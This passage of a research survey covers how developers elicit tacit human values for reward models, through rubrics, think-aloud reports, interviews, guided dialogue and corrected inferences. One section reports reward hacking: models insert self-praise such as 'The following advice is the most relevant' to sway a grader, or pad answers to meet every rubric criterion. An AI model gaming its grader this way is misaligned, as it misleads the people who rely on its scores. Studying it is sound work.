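Vague words cause more trouble once a language model has to apply them to thousands of responses. *Autorubric* (2026) sorted criteria by their wording and found more disagreement over those that called for critical analysis, such as judging strengths and limitations (27.9%), than over criteria in general (21.5%). Disagreement was even higher (36.7%) over criteria with numerical thresholds, which might seem the easiest to apply, but there were only 30 judgements of that kind.

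Rewriting a criterion more clearly may not bring it closer to what people meant. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without guidance from human judgements could make language models agree more with each other but not with people. A one-off rewrite changed their agreement with people by less than 0.01 on every dataset. Suppose a language model replaces "restrained" with "contains no more than one expression of sympathy". Graders would then agree almost perfectly, but our reader might not mind a second expression. A developer should therefore check whether graders using the clearer wording agree with the reader's choices as well as with each other.

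### Fluent writers and supplied criteria

Collecting text gives more influence to people who write easily. In the scoring rule for the full version of CoVal, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so a criterion that one participant writes and rates 10 has as much weight as a supplied criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average. A participant who writes three criteria can do this three times. A participant who ranks the responses carefully but can't explain the ranking affects the rubric only by rating the supplied criteria.

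Good writers may also produce more effective critiques. In an earlier experiment, Scheurer and colleagues wrote the critiques themselves, often describing what the improved summary should contain. A model trained on 100 of these critiques outperformed the GPT-3 model they started with. When they later used 100 critiques from hired annotators, which were more varied, the trained model did worse than the starting model. They suspect the difference in the critiques was a major cause, though they had also changed other parts of the method.

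Giving people criteria to rate helps those who struggle to write, but it can also influence what they say. CoVal's participants saw six criteria before writing their own, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that these may have anchored the answers. The answers Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied show signs of a similar effect. The question mentioned professional help and storytelling as examples of different contexts, and people often repeated those examples. They may have cared about the distinction between contexts anyway, but the wording makes it impossible to tell.

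A supplied criterion can help people express tacit values, or it can mislead them. A reader may recognise "leaves the family room for their own feelings" as exactly what they had been unable to say, or may rate it highly because it sounds considerate. A developer could ask half the participants to write criteria before seeing any, and the other half to rate supplied ones first. If the second group's ratings predict their choices better than the first group's criteria do, the supplied wording has probably helped them express something real. If the groups give different answers but the ratings predict choices no better, the developer has found an anchoring effect.

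### Rubrics that models learn to exploit

A rubric that accurately describes good responses at first can become misleading during training, because the model learns whatever raises its score. Rezaei and colleagues describe models that praise their own answers with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which can lead the grader to score the advice as relevant. A generic rule against bad answers may miss this self-praise, because the people who wrote the rubric didn't expect it.

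Responses can also get full marks while containing things nobody wanted. Rezaei and colleagues use the example of a chemistry question about how to test for carbon dioxide. If the only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky, an answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility scores as well as a concise one. They found that rubrics tend to list what a good response should contain more than what it should avoid.

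This bias is especially bad for a value like restraint, which is mostly about what to leave out. A rubric for condolence messages might ask for the dead person's name, an expression of sympathy, a happy memory and an offer of help. A model could learn to include all four in every message, at length, and score perfectly. Our reader would find these messages intrusive, but might not think to write a criterion against them until they had seen one.

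Rezaei and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an incomplete rubric can distort training. They assume that the true reward is a weighted list of criteria, some of which are missing from the rubric. The training update from the rubric then differs from the one the true reward would produce by an amount at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding missing criteria lowers this limit. For tacit values, though, the assumption is doubtful, because a reader's standard may not break down into separate yes-or-no statements, in which case no list of them would be complete.

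### Deriving criteria from comparisons

One way to address these problems is to derive criteria from comparisons, so that nobody has to think of them in advance. Rezaei and colleagues do this throughout training. For each prompt, they pair responses from the current model with responses from an earlier version. Another language model lists the differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. The researchers remove duplicates and add the rest to the human-written rubric before the next update.

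This raised the win rate on general-purpose prompts from 62.2% to 68.2%. On AlpacaEval, a public test of how well models follow instructions, the win rate rose from 46.4% to 55.0%, but only from 28.0% to 30.4% after a correction for length, so much of the gain on that test may have come from longer answers. Deriving criteria from single responses instead of pairs worked less well on AlpacaEval, with an uncorrected win rate of 48.1%. A language model seems to identify what matters more easily when it compares two responses, and a comparison may also help our reader notice how much A presumes.

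However, the language model, rather than people, made these comparisons and selected which differences were important, so the new criteria may prevent cheating without bringing the rubric closer to anyone's tacit values. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) starts from preference data instead. A language model proposes criteria that might explain why one response in a pair was better. It then uses those criteria to predict the choice, and revises them if the prediction is wrong. A second stage reduces the resulting pool to a small set of criteria that differ as much as possible from each other.

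With criteria derived from 70 pairs that people had judged, few enough for one person to judge in an afternoon, the small language model Qwen3-8B improved at judging responses. Its accuracy rose from 74.4% to 80.9% on one test, and its average over four such tests rose from 81.8% to 84.6%. However, a somewhat larger model got worse on one of the tests.

The method is less certain to work for one reader, because it assumes that the criteria behind people's preferences apply widely. Its check is also easy to pass. If the reader prefers B and A is longer, "prefer the shorter message" would pass just as well as "prefer the more restrained message", and the second stage might even be more likely to keep both criteria because they are so different.

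Criteria can also come from a reward model that has already learned from many choices. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model at OpenAI to write rubrics that reproduce a reward model's preferences. The language model proposes rubrics, and a second one uses each rubric to judge pairs of responses. Training rewards the rubrics that lead to judgements closest to the reward model's.

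The researchers compared reward models trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users with models trained on the preferences of experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The rubric for ordinary users gave weight to concrete results "even if minor inaccuracies", and included a preference for confident answers that accept the user's premise. The experts' rubric put more weight on accuracy and on doing exactly what the user had asked. The groups also judged different prompts and responses, so differences between the people don't fully explain the contrast. For web pages, a reward model trained on judgements of appearance gave a higher score to a page with a better layout even though its buttons didn't work.

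Rubrics derived from people's choices can expose standards that people apply without stating, including some they might reject if they read them. For example, few people would write "agree with me, and sound confident" as a criterion, even if their choices follow it. But a derived rubric is a language model's guess at why people chose as they did, and another rubric might fit the choices equally well.

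These rubrics also leave some of the pattern unexplained. For the ordinary users, rubrics trained to match the reward model reached about 76% accuracy on new pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained directly on the users' choices. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model helps by smoothing out noise in individual choices. Some of the pairs that the better rubrics got wrong were probably close calls, and the language model may have misapplied the rubric to others. The rest may depend on qualities that the reward model learned from people's choices but the rubric didn't put into words.

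## Spoken reflection and guided dialogue

When a rubric fails to explain someone's choices, a developer can talk to that person. People who speak while judging can voice thoughts they would leave out of a written reason, and an interviewer can ask what a vague remark means. But an interviewer can also disturb the judgement or suggest an answer, so the usefulness of the answers depends heavily on what the interviewer asks for.

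### Voicing thoughts and explaining them

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists distrusted what people said about their own thinking. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that their colleagues were lumping together methods that work differently. They divided spoken reports into three levels, according to how much extra work the speaking requires. At level 1, people say words that are already in their minds. At level 2, they put into words a thought that had another form, such as an image. At level 3, they select certain thoughts or come up with something they wouldn't otherwise have thought about, such as a reason.

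Thinking aloud means staying at levels 1 and 2. Reading message A, our reader might murmur "you must be heartbroken... oh dear, no". To explain that reaction, the reader would have to stop and work out what was wrong with the phrase. Ericsson and Simon predicted that thinking aloud might slow people slightly but wouldn't change the course of their thinking, whereas explaining would change it by bringing in new information.

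A 2011 meta-analysis by Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best supports this prediction. It combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke during a task with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on performance (average correlation −0.03), while describing or explaining thoughts improved it. People tended to take longer in both cases.

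Better performance is little reason to ask people to explain a preference between two letters, because that preference has no right answer. Explaining may change their thinking and lead them to a different choice, as it did for the women who gave reasons for liking posters. Thinking aloud is the safer instruction, though a test score could miss a change in what people prefer. Choi and Arguello caution in *The Effects of Thinking Aloud on Participants during Search and Sensemaking* that it can influence people too. A developer could check for this by having readers judge half their pairs in silence.

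Spoken thoughts can also show how someone reached an answer. In *Tell Us What You Really Think*, Byrd and Sirota (2021) had people think aloud while answering questions designed to tempt them into a particular mistake. Thinking aloud didn't significantly change their scores. Most correct answers involved reflection, but 20% to 31% did not, and about a quarter of the tempting wrong answers did, so the answers alone would have been a poor guide to who had stopped to think. A transcript could likewise help distinguish a reader who chose B after thinking it over from one who chose it at a glance.

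Thinking aloud is limited as a way to capture tacit values because people can voice only what they are attending to. In Ericsson and Simon's example, someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head could report the intermediate result 315 on the way to 765. Someone adding 3 and 4 just remembers the answer, so they have no steps to report. Practice makes more steps automatic, so a chaplain who has read thousands of condolence letters may say nothing useful before choosing B, though this is less misleading than a made-up reason would be.

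Ericsson and Simon argued that reports in studies like Nisbett and Wilson's were inaccurate because people were asked about things they had never attended to and had to guess. They also distrusted general questions asked after many trials. A reader who is asked "How do you judge these letters?" may describe how one ought to judge them, whereas "What went through your mind when you read this one?" prompts the reader to recall a specific experience.

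### Speaking instead of typing

People give longer answers when they speak than when they type. In *We Need to Talk*, Galasso, Nannicini and Nozza (2024) randomly assigned people in three Italian surveys to record or type their answers to open questions. The surveys covered artificial intelligence, pensions and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and produced 7,766 usable answers. Spoken answers averaged about 25 words and typed ones about 11. The spoken answers had simpler vocabulary and more repetition, so the extra words could have been padding.

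Galasso and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge whether each answer was highly informative, meaning that it explained its reasoning, gave examples or dealt with the complexity of the topic. About 21.5% of spoken answers met this standard, compared with 12.2% of typed ones. The researchers told the model to disregard length, but longer answers still have more room for examples. Using another model, they found that spoken answers were 3 percentage points more likely to mention personal experience, which 8% of all answers did. They suggest that people who type have time to reread and remove things, while speech stays closer to the first thought.

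That first thought may be valuable evidence about a tacit value. A reader who says "my aunt got a card like this and threw it away" might never have mentioned it if asked for "reasons" on a form. Speech could also preserve hesitation and tone of voice, but Galasso and colleagues analysed transcripts, which lose most of that.

The biggest problem was getting people to speak. Only 65% of those assigned to speak finished the survey, compared with 98% of those assigned to type. The higher dropout rate cancels most of speech's advantage in informative answers. If 100 people started in each group and everyone who finished answered one question, the speakers would give about 14 highly informative answers and the typists 12. Speakers also skipped more questions, often by recording silence. People who are comfortable talking to a machine may judge differently from those who give up, so losing the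 latter could bias a reward model as well as shrink its training data.

How spoken answers are captured also matters. *Testing the Use of Voice Input in a Smartphone Web Survey* compared typing with voice recording on Android phones and with dictation on iPhones. Recording produced longer and more elaborate answers than typing, but far more missing ones. Dictation lost only slightly more people than typing, but its answers contained less information. The two groups used different phones, so this isn't a clean comparison of recording with dictation. Revilla and Couper (2026), in *Expanding Survey Response Options*, still describe getting people to use their voices as a challenge, and tested ways to encourage it while letting people type instead.

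These surveys measured the answers themselves and didn't train one reward model on speech and another on writing to see which predicted new judgements better, the comparison a developer would need. Participants in Hitzig and colleagues' CoVal, for example, wrote their criteria. Large collections of speech paired with choices are feasible, however. *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* uses 44,038 transcripts of people thinking aloud, each matched with the risky choice the person was making. A similar collection for condolence messages, with some readers typing their thoughts and others speaking them, would allow a direct test of which format better predicts held-out choices.

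### Twenty interviews about kidneys

An interview can reveal structure that a set of choices would hide. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) recorded online interviews with 20 Americans about who should get a donated kidney. The interviewers asked participants to imagine helping a hospital committee write its rules for allocating kidneys. Participants said which features of a patient should count, then chose between the patients in each of three pairs and talked through their reasons. The first pair required a trade-off between two features that the participant had called relevant. The other two were pairs on which people had often reversed their answers in the study by Boerstler and colleagues.

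Ten of the 20 people used thresholds or other non-linear rules. One person counted dependents only as "some" or "none", reasoning that a parent's death would cause enormous suffering whether it left one child or two. The same person ignored a two-year difference in waiting time as too small to matter. Another first compared how many years of life each patient would gain, and looked at dependents only if those figures were close. Some people said that dependents mattered only if they were young.

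A linear model, which adds up weighted features, would misdescribe the person who counted dependents as "some" or "none". Suppose that person gives a patient one point for having any dependents, however many. Patients with none, one and two dependents then get 0, 1 and 1 points. The best-fitting straight line rises by half a point per dependent, so it gives the first dependent half the weight the person did and adds half a point for the second, where the person adds nothing.

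A linear model cannot reproduce some rules that consider features in order. Suppose someone saves whichever patient would gain more years of life, unless the difference is under five years. In that case they choose by dependents, and if the patients are equal on that, by who has waited longer. To match this person's choices when the life gains differ by four years, a linear model has to make dependents and a longer wait each outweigh four years of life. A patient with both advantages would then beat someone who stood to gain six more years, whereas the person would have saved the one with six more years based on life gain alone.

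The interviews also recorded how certain people were. Four changed their minds about something they had said earlier. One of them had said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence, and some wanted more information before they could be sure. One person explained a choice and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A click would record the choice without showing how certain the person was.

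However, the interviews can't show that these rules caused the choices. People were explaining their decisions as well as making them, which puts the task at Ericsson and Simon's third level. They were also speaking as members of a committee, who might well favour a rule they could defend. Keswani and colleagues noticed that some people confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend, and they acknowledge that their analysis can't detect considerations people used but didn't mention. When the interviewers showed people five descriptions of decision strategies, many said the closest to their own was giving features weights and adding them up. Those people could say which features mattered more, but not by how much.

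With only three choices per person, nobody could test whether the stated rules predicted choices better than a linear model. Linear models often predict judgements well even when people describe their thinking differently. A fair test would need a few dozen more choices from each person, made without talking. The researchers could fit a linear model to some of these choices, write each person's stated rule as a formula, and see which better predicted the rest.

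### A dialogue that becomes a reward model

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that interviews a person and then uses the conversation as a reward model. In their first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo judged whether a character in a simple computer grid world was behaving respectfully. The grid has four small orchards, each belonging to one character. A blue character earns rewards for picking apples, including in its neighbours' orchards, but not for clearing up garbage.

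The conversation took place in a text chat and went as follows:

1. The system sorted many recordings of the blue character into groups of similar behaviour and picked the most typical recording from each, so that a few examples would cover a wide range.
2. The person watched these and explained, in one to three sentences each, whether the behaviour was respectful.
3. A language model read the explanations, guessed which features the person was using, and suggested others. It might say that staying in one's own orchard seemed to be the key factor, and ask whether picking up garbage should count too.
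4. The person said whether the guess was right and whether the other features mattered. Anyone who had changed their mind could go back and explain the recordings again, which seven of the 21 did.
5. The language model then judged a new set of recordings, and the person explained the one it was least sure about.

The system measured how unsure it was from the probabilities it gave to the words "respectful" and "disrespectful":

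uncertainty = 1 − | probability of "respectful" − probability of "disrespectful" |

Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.02. In principle the system can repeat the last step until every uncertainty is low enough, but the study allowed only one round. To score a new recording, the language model reads the whole conversation and a text version of the recording, then chooses the more probable word.

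After the dialogue, everyone labelled the same 50 recordings. Blair and colleagues used 20 of these to test the system and the other 30 to train ordinary neural networks for comparison. They did the same with nine people who decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. For respect, they report balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on respectful and disrespectful cases so that always giving the commoner answer scores 50%. For driving, they report ordinary accuracy:

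| Method | Respect (21 people) | Driving (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Same approach without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| One network per person, 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| One network for everybody | 48% | 77% |

The last two rows for driving show networks that received each scene as a list of numbers. Reflection helped in both studies, but on the driving dilemmas a small network trained on one person's labels beat the dialogue by 14 percentage points.

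### Why labels won on the driving dilemmas

Blair and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to how much people agreed. In the orchard study, people had very different ideas of respect. Together they used 12 features, and only two people used the same set. One person cared only whether the character stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven features each. A network trained on everybody's labels therefore did no better than guessing. In the driving study, eight of the nine people wanted to minimise deaths and eight cared whether pedestrians were obeying traffic rules, so pooling their labels worked well.

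Agreement explains the success of the pooled network better than that of the individual networks, which were trained without anyone else's labels. For the individual networks, the format of the data probably matters more. In the driving dilemmas, each network received 26 numbers describing the scene, so 30 labels could be enough to learn how much one person cared about the things described. In the orchard, the networks received maps of where everything was at each moment, so they would have had to learn that "clears up garbage before taking apples" was a relevant pattern.

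The driving study offers some support for this explanation. When Blair and colleagues gave individual networks a picture of each scene instead of the 26 numbers, accuracy fell to 67%, about the same as with the dialogue. The picture networks also had a different design, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that labels do best when someone has already named the relevant features. Nobody has done that for condolence letters, so a conversation with a reader about a few letters might be more useful than 30 labels, because the reader can point out the feature that matters.

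Blair and colleagues emphasise that the dialogue needs few examples, only four per person in the first study and six in the second, but it takes longer than labelling. The orchard dialogue lasted 16 minutes on average, while 30 labels would have taken about eight minutes at the speed people worked. In the driving study, the dialogue took over 18 minutes, compared with about seven for 30 labels. A developer could have collected more than 70 labels in 18 minutes.

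These results are also imprecise. The advantage of reflection on the driving dilemmas could plausibly be from 4 to 27 percentage points. Each person's score is based on 20 test cases, and if only five of the recordings were disrespectful, one mistake among those five would lower their balanced accuracy by ten points. The language model was GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than today's models. A current model would probably make better sense of the same conversations, but it might also do better without the reflection, so GPT-3.5's scores are a poor guide to how large the gap would be now.

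### Where the gain came from

The extra 9 and 12 points don't necessarily mean that reflection helped people understand their values. According to an earlier account of the same studies, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), nobody used the version without reflection separately. The researchers built it from the explanations the same people had given before the reflection began, so the full version had more text to learn from. When someone replies "yes, staying in its orchard is the main thing, and garbage doesn't matter", the reward model learns something useful even if the person already knew it.

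A less welcome explanation is that the dialogue changed the standard the system was meant to learn. People labelled the test recordings after the conversation, so someone who had never thought about garbage until the system mentioned it might have decided that it mattered and labelled the recordings accordingly. The full version had that part of the conversation as input and could predict the new labels. The version without reflection had information only about the old standard and would get them wrong. The full system would then score higher for predicting a value it had suggested.

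The study's closing interviews suggest that this happened to some extent. Five of the 21 people reconsidered or revised their idea of respect after seeing the system's alternatives, though at least one other person kept their original view. Blair and colleagues see these changes as evidence that reflection is valuable. That may be right, but accuracy on labels collected afterwards doesn't show whether people understood their own values better or had just adopted the system's suggestions. If people had also labelled some recordings before the dialogue, the researchers could have checked whether the final reward model predicted those labels as well.

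### Moral graphs and values cards

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, used guided dialogue to collect values from 500 people chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and politics. Each person picked one of three contentious requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion, and GPT-4 interviewed them in a text chat about what the chatbot should consider when responding.

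GPT-4, the interviewer, had to help people get from opinions to what Klingefjord and colleagues call values, which they define by what a person pays attention to when choosing. Only things the person cares about for their own sake count. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it's open, which is a practical requirement, and that it's quiet enough for an intimate talk, which reflects a value. If someone offered a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 could ask what good thing it protects, when the person had lived by it, or whom they admired for living by it. Even people who began with "Abortion is murder" could reach a value this way, and 97% of participants reached one.

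The result is a values card, with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. Cards can separate meanings that share one word. Klingefjord and colleagues show three cards for honesty. One is about how strong the evidence for a claim is, another is about how the listener might misunderstand, and the third is about whether the words feel true to the speaker. A card for our reader might be called "Room to grieve" and list phrases that tell the family what they feel, and places where the writer could have said more but didn't. A language model could judge a letter more easily with such a list than with the word "restraint".

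GPT-4 then wrote short stories in which someone moved from living by one card to living by another, and participants said whether the character had become wiser. When most participants agreed that the character had, the researchers drew an arrow from the first card to the second for that kind of situation. The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers identified the leading values with PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages, which gives more weight to arrows from highly ranked cards.

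In a survey afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process. When shown their own card next to its neighbours in the graph, 89% thought it had ended up in a fair place. This high endorsement doesn't show that the cards describe how people judge. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model for later work, but they could have tested prediction by asking people to choose between chatbot responses and checking whether each person's choices matched their card.

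One of their results suggests that people may endorse cards rather easily. Participants saw cards written for their own request mixed with cards written for the other two, and picked those they thought wise to apply. They chose cards from other requests 38.3% of the time and cards from their own 38.2% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values carry over to new situations. The rates would also be similar if the cards were so agreeable that people would accept them almost anywhere.

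The definition of a value causes a further difficulty for tacit values. A card lists what people say they attend to, but Harries found with the family doctors that attending to something isn't the same as being influenced by it. Polanyi made a stronger claim, that a skilled judge relies on details without attending to them directly. The definition also rules out some honest answers. A person who really judges by a rule will get a card that describes something else, because the interviewer keeps asking until it has an answer that fits the format.

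### Leading questions and the wish to please

Even a neutral question reveals what the questioner wants to know. Ericsson and Simon compared three ways of learning that someone had used a particular step to solve a problem. For our reader, the weakest evidence would be a "yes" to "did restraint matter to you?", which the reader could give without remembering the judgement. A better question is "did anything in particular matter, and if so what?" The best evidence would come from a reader who, while thinking aloud, objects that A tells the family how to feel. Questions can also affect later answers, because someone who has heard the word "restraint" once may start looking for it in every letter.

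Facts supplied by an interviewer can have the same effect. In the kidney study, the interviewers mentioned as background that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Some people then counted waiting time only when it fell within that range. They took this threshold from the briefing, though they may have been reasoning well from a relevant fact.

People may also go along with a suggestion out of politeness, or because agreeing is the quickest way to finish. They find it especially easy to accept a guess about their own motives. In Wu's experiment, people rarely objected even to false statements about a choice they had made moments earlier. A guess that our reader cares about warmth is much harder to check than those statements, and the reader would sincerely agree with it.

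Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in their stories. GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change of values look like a gain in wisdom, so a vote that the character became wiser may partly reflect good storytelling. They suggest using real accounts from participants' own conversations instead. Another check would be to give some participants the reverse story, in which the character moves from the second value to the first. If people called the character wiser in both versions, their votes would be a response to the storytelling rather than to the change of values.

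An interviewer who never suggests anything may learn nothing from a reader who values restraint but has no word for it. A sensible order would be to collect some choices in silence, then have the reader think aloud, then ask open questions, and offer suggestions only at the end. The transcript would show who mentioned each idea first. A criterion the reader raised unprompted deserves more trust than one the interviewer suggested and the reader accepted.

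### Finding a value or creating one

The silent choices from the start of the session can help show whether the interviewer's suggestion named an existing value or created a new one. If "restraint" only gives our reader a word for a standard they already had, it should explain the earlier choices as well as the later ones, and the reader should keep picking B over A about 86% of the time. Suppose the interviewer instead suggests that a good letter mentions the dead person by name. If the reader starts to favor such letters only after that remark, the conversation has changed their standard.

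A developer could strengthen this test by randomly giving readers different suggestions, for example telling half about restraint and half about names. If each group adopts the suggestion it heard, the dialogue is mostly creating values. If both groups describe restraint, even though the interviewer mentioned it to only one, the dialogue is more likely to be finding a value readers already held. Asking readers to make more choices a few weeks later would show whether an adopted value lasts.

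Creating a value is sometimes acceptable. Some people in the kidney interviews changed their minds when the interviewer merely asked for their reasons. They may never have had to decide whether dependents should count, in which case there was no earlier answer to preserve. Klingefjord and colleagues go further and treat changes in people's values as moral learning that a developer should try to capture. Their participants said they came away with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. Feeling clearer is weak evidence of learning, though, since people who analysed their reasons in Wilson and LaFleur's experiment grew more confident but predicted their own behaviour less accurately.

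Whether the new value is an improvement depends partly on how the person came to it. One reader might give up a preference for warmth after the interviewer shows them a widow's account of the letters she received. Another might give it up because a chatbot listed "restraint" among the things they could consider. Both readers would produce the same rubric, and it could predict their later choices equally well. But the first reader has learned something about grieving people and could say what would make them prefer warmth again.

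## Inferred reasons that people check and correct

An interviewer who suggests values has to guess what a person might care about. The guesses should be better if they start from the person's own choices. In a hybrid design, the person makes judgements, a model infers and states what could explain them, and the person accepts or corrects the result. Our reader would pick message B over message A, see "You value restraint" on the screen, and say whether that was right, without having to come up with the word "restraint" themselves.

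In this design, people recognise a value instead of producing it. Some of Reilly and Doherty's students could recognise their own inferred weights even though they stated their priorities poorly. People are also good at matching a named value to an example. In *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), people learned which of two values a user preferred, then predicted the user's choice, and they picked the option that expressed the preferred value in 91% of 200 trials. But they already knew what the user valued, whereas someone checking an inferred reason has to decide whether a statement about themselves is true.

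### Finding dimensions that have names

Wojtowicz and colleagues built a hybrid system to deal with the problem that a few dozen choices can't determine 4,096 weights. It starts by finding a short list of named dimensions, without using any human choices:

1. The system draws 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. A language model gives five reasons why someone might choose each option in a pair. The instructions ask for general tastes that would apply to other options too.
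3. The language model merges these reasons into common themes, then condenses the themes into a list of dimensions. Each has a name and a description of its low and high ends.
4. For each dimension, the language model compares pairs of options and says which has more of the quality. The Bradley-Terry model turns these answers into a score for every option.
5. A regression finds the combination of the 4,096 numbers that best reproduces the scores, so the system can place a new option on the dimension from its text alone.

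For films, the ten dimensions included emotional depth, humour, action and suspense. The system describes each choice only by how much the two films differ on these dimensions, so it has to estimate ten weights instead of 4,096.

### Turning corrections into weights

After each choice, the system shows statements about the three dimensions on which the two options differed most. If the chosen film had much less action than the other, the person might see "You aren't into action intensity". These statements are based only on the latest choice, so many will be wrong.

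Wojtowicz and colleagues tried two kinds of feedback. Some people could only accept or remove each statement. Others could change its level, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love". Each level stands for a number, negative for a dislike and zero for indifference, and a removed statement also counts as zero. The system averages the numbers for each dimension and rescales them to match the overall size of the weights estimated from choices alone. The result is a prior, an estimate that pulls the final weights towards it. The system then looks for the weights that make this loss as small as possible:

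loss = −Σ log σ((2yₜ − 1) uₜ·θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

- θ is the list of weights to estimate, one for each named dimension.
- t is the number of the choice, and Σ adds up the results for all the choices.
- uₜ lists how much more of each quality the first option has than the second. uₜ·θ multiplies each difference by its weight and adds the results, which gives the difference in value.
- yₜ is 1 if the person chose the first option and 0 if they chose the second, so 2yₜ − 1 is either 1 or −1.
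- σ is the Bradley-Terry model's logistic function.
- ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets how strongly to pull the weights towards zero.
- θ̄ is the prior from the person's feedback, and μ sets how strongly to pull the weights towards it.

Suppose the system has seen only one choice, B over A. B is more restrained but also cooler, so without feedback the system infers that the reader likes restraint and dislikes warmth. With λ and μ both set to 1, feedback would change the weights as follows:

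| Feedback | Warmth | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.34 | 0.34 |
| Implies that restraint matters four times as much | −0.15 | 0.45 |
| Implies that warmth matters four times as much | −0.08 | 0.37 |

Accurate feedback removes more than half of the false dislike of warmth. If a reader wrongly believes that warmth matters most, their feedback narrows the gap between the weights but doesn't reverse their order, because the choice of B still counts.

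### Experiments on dilemmas and films

Wojtowicz and colleagues registered their predictions, then tested the system on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films. After five practice questions that taught them the dimensions, people made 20 choices, each time picking the action that was "more ethical or understandable" or the film they would rather watch right now. One group only made choices, a second could accept or remove statements, and a third could change the level of each statement.

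The researchers measured accuracy by predicting each choice from the same person's other choices. The table shows the gains in percentage points:

| Change to the model | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding feedback from accepting or removing statements | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding feedback from changing levels | +2.3 | +2.6 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the −0.7, for which the data make a true gain of much more than one point unlikely. One choice in 20 is five points, so the named dimensions helped the model correctly predict about one and a half more choices per person.

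Random dimensions are a weak baseline, though, because they were ten arbitrary combinations of the 4,096 numbers, the same ten for everyone. A harder comparison uses a purely statistical method, which picks the ten unnamed combinations on which the options vary most. The named dimensions predicted better than these on dilemmas and about equally well on films, so restricting the model to dimensions that people can read didn't reduce accuracy.

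The experiments may also have influenced the choices they measured. Everyone learned the names of the dimensions before choosing, which could have drawn their attention to those qualities. People who gave feedback also saw statements about themselves between choices, and someone who had just accepted "You value privacy" may then have favoured privacy. Collecting some choices before showing any names would help rule this out.

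The gains from feedback also depended on the settings, especially μ. The figures in the table come from settings that the researchers chose using some participants and tested on others. With the more cautious settings used during the experiment, accepting or removing statements added 1.8 points on dilemmas and 0.1 on films. Changing levels added 1.1 points on dilemmas and 0.5 on films, and neither gain was statistically significant. Wojtowicz and colleagues recommend a pilot study with about 50 people to find a suitable μ for each new topic.

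### Corrections help most when choices are few

When the researchers trained the model on only a few of a person's choices, it was much more accurate with feedback than with named dimensions alone. The gap closed as they added more choices, because each choice adds a term to the sum in the formula while the pull towards the prior stays equally strong. The choices therefore gradually outweigh the feedback.

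For example, after a reader chooses B over A once, the system can learn from a single correction whether the reader dislikes warmth or just cares more about restraint. It could learn the same thing without any words from a few choices between B and C, which are equally restrained.

Corrections are therefore most useful when someone has just started using a system, and less useful after they have made hundreds of choices. But a mistaken correction also does the most damage early, when there are few choices to outweigh it. The experiments don't show whether feedback is the best use of a person's time, because every group made 20 choices. People who skipped the statements might have made several more choices in the time they saved.

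### Preferring a summary that predicts no better

At the end of the experiment, people in the feedback groups compared two summaries of their preferences, one based on their choices and feedback and the other on their choices alone. Each summary showed the five dimensions the person seemed to value most and the five they seemed to value least. For both dilemmas and films, people preferred the summary that used their feedback.

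This preference was about twice as strong for films as for dilemmas. Among people who could only accept or remove statements, it averaged 1.07 points on a six-point scale for films and 0.47 for dilemmas. Yet accepting or removing statements did not make predictions about films more accurate. The same people rated a sample prediction from the model with feedback as more accurate than one from the model without it.

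One likely reason is that the preferred summary repeated what people had just said. Someone who has kept "You love humor intensity" several times will naturally prefer a summary with humour near the top, even if they are wrong about their own taste, just as our reader would approve of a summary that put warmth first. The preference may have been stronger for films because most people have talked about films all their lives and have a ready description of what they like.

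The summaries could also have been accurate in ways the choices didn't show. Someone who loves serious historical films may still want a comedy on the evening of the experiment. Choices made over several weeks would better test whether the summary described a lasting taste. But people's approval rose whether or not accuracy did, so a developer can't use approval alone to tell an accurate summary from one that merely sounds right.

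Research on music has found something similar. In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025) had language models describe the taste of 64 employees of the streaming company Deezer from their listening histories. The employees rated descriptions of their own taste higher than descriptions of other people's, so they recognised something of themselves. However, their ratings were only weakly related to how well the descriptions worked for recommending music.

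The ratings also depended more on which language model wrote the description than on whether it covered a month or a year of listening. In one case, three models described the same 15 tracks, and the listener rated their descriptions 4, 7 and 4 out of 7. Another listener was sad that the descriptions left out genres they loved but rarely played. That objection may be correct even though including those genres would barely help predict what the person plays next.

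### Compressing a person's ratings into text

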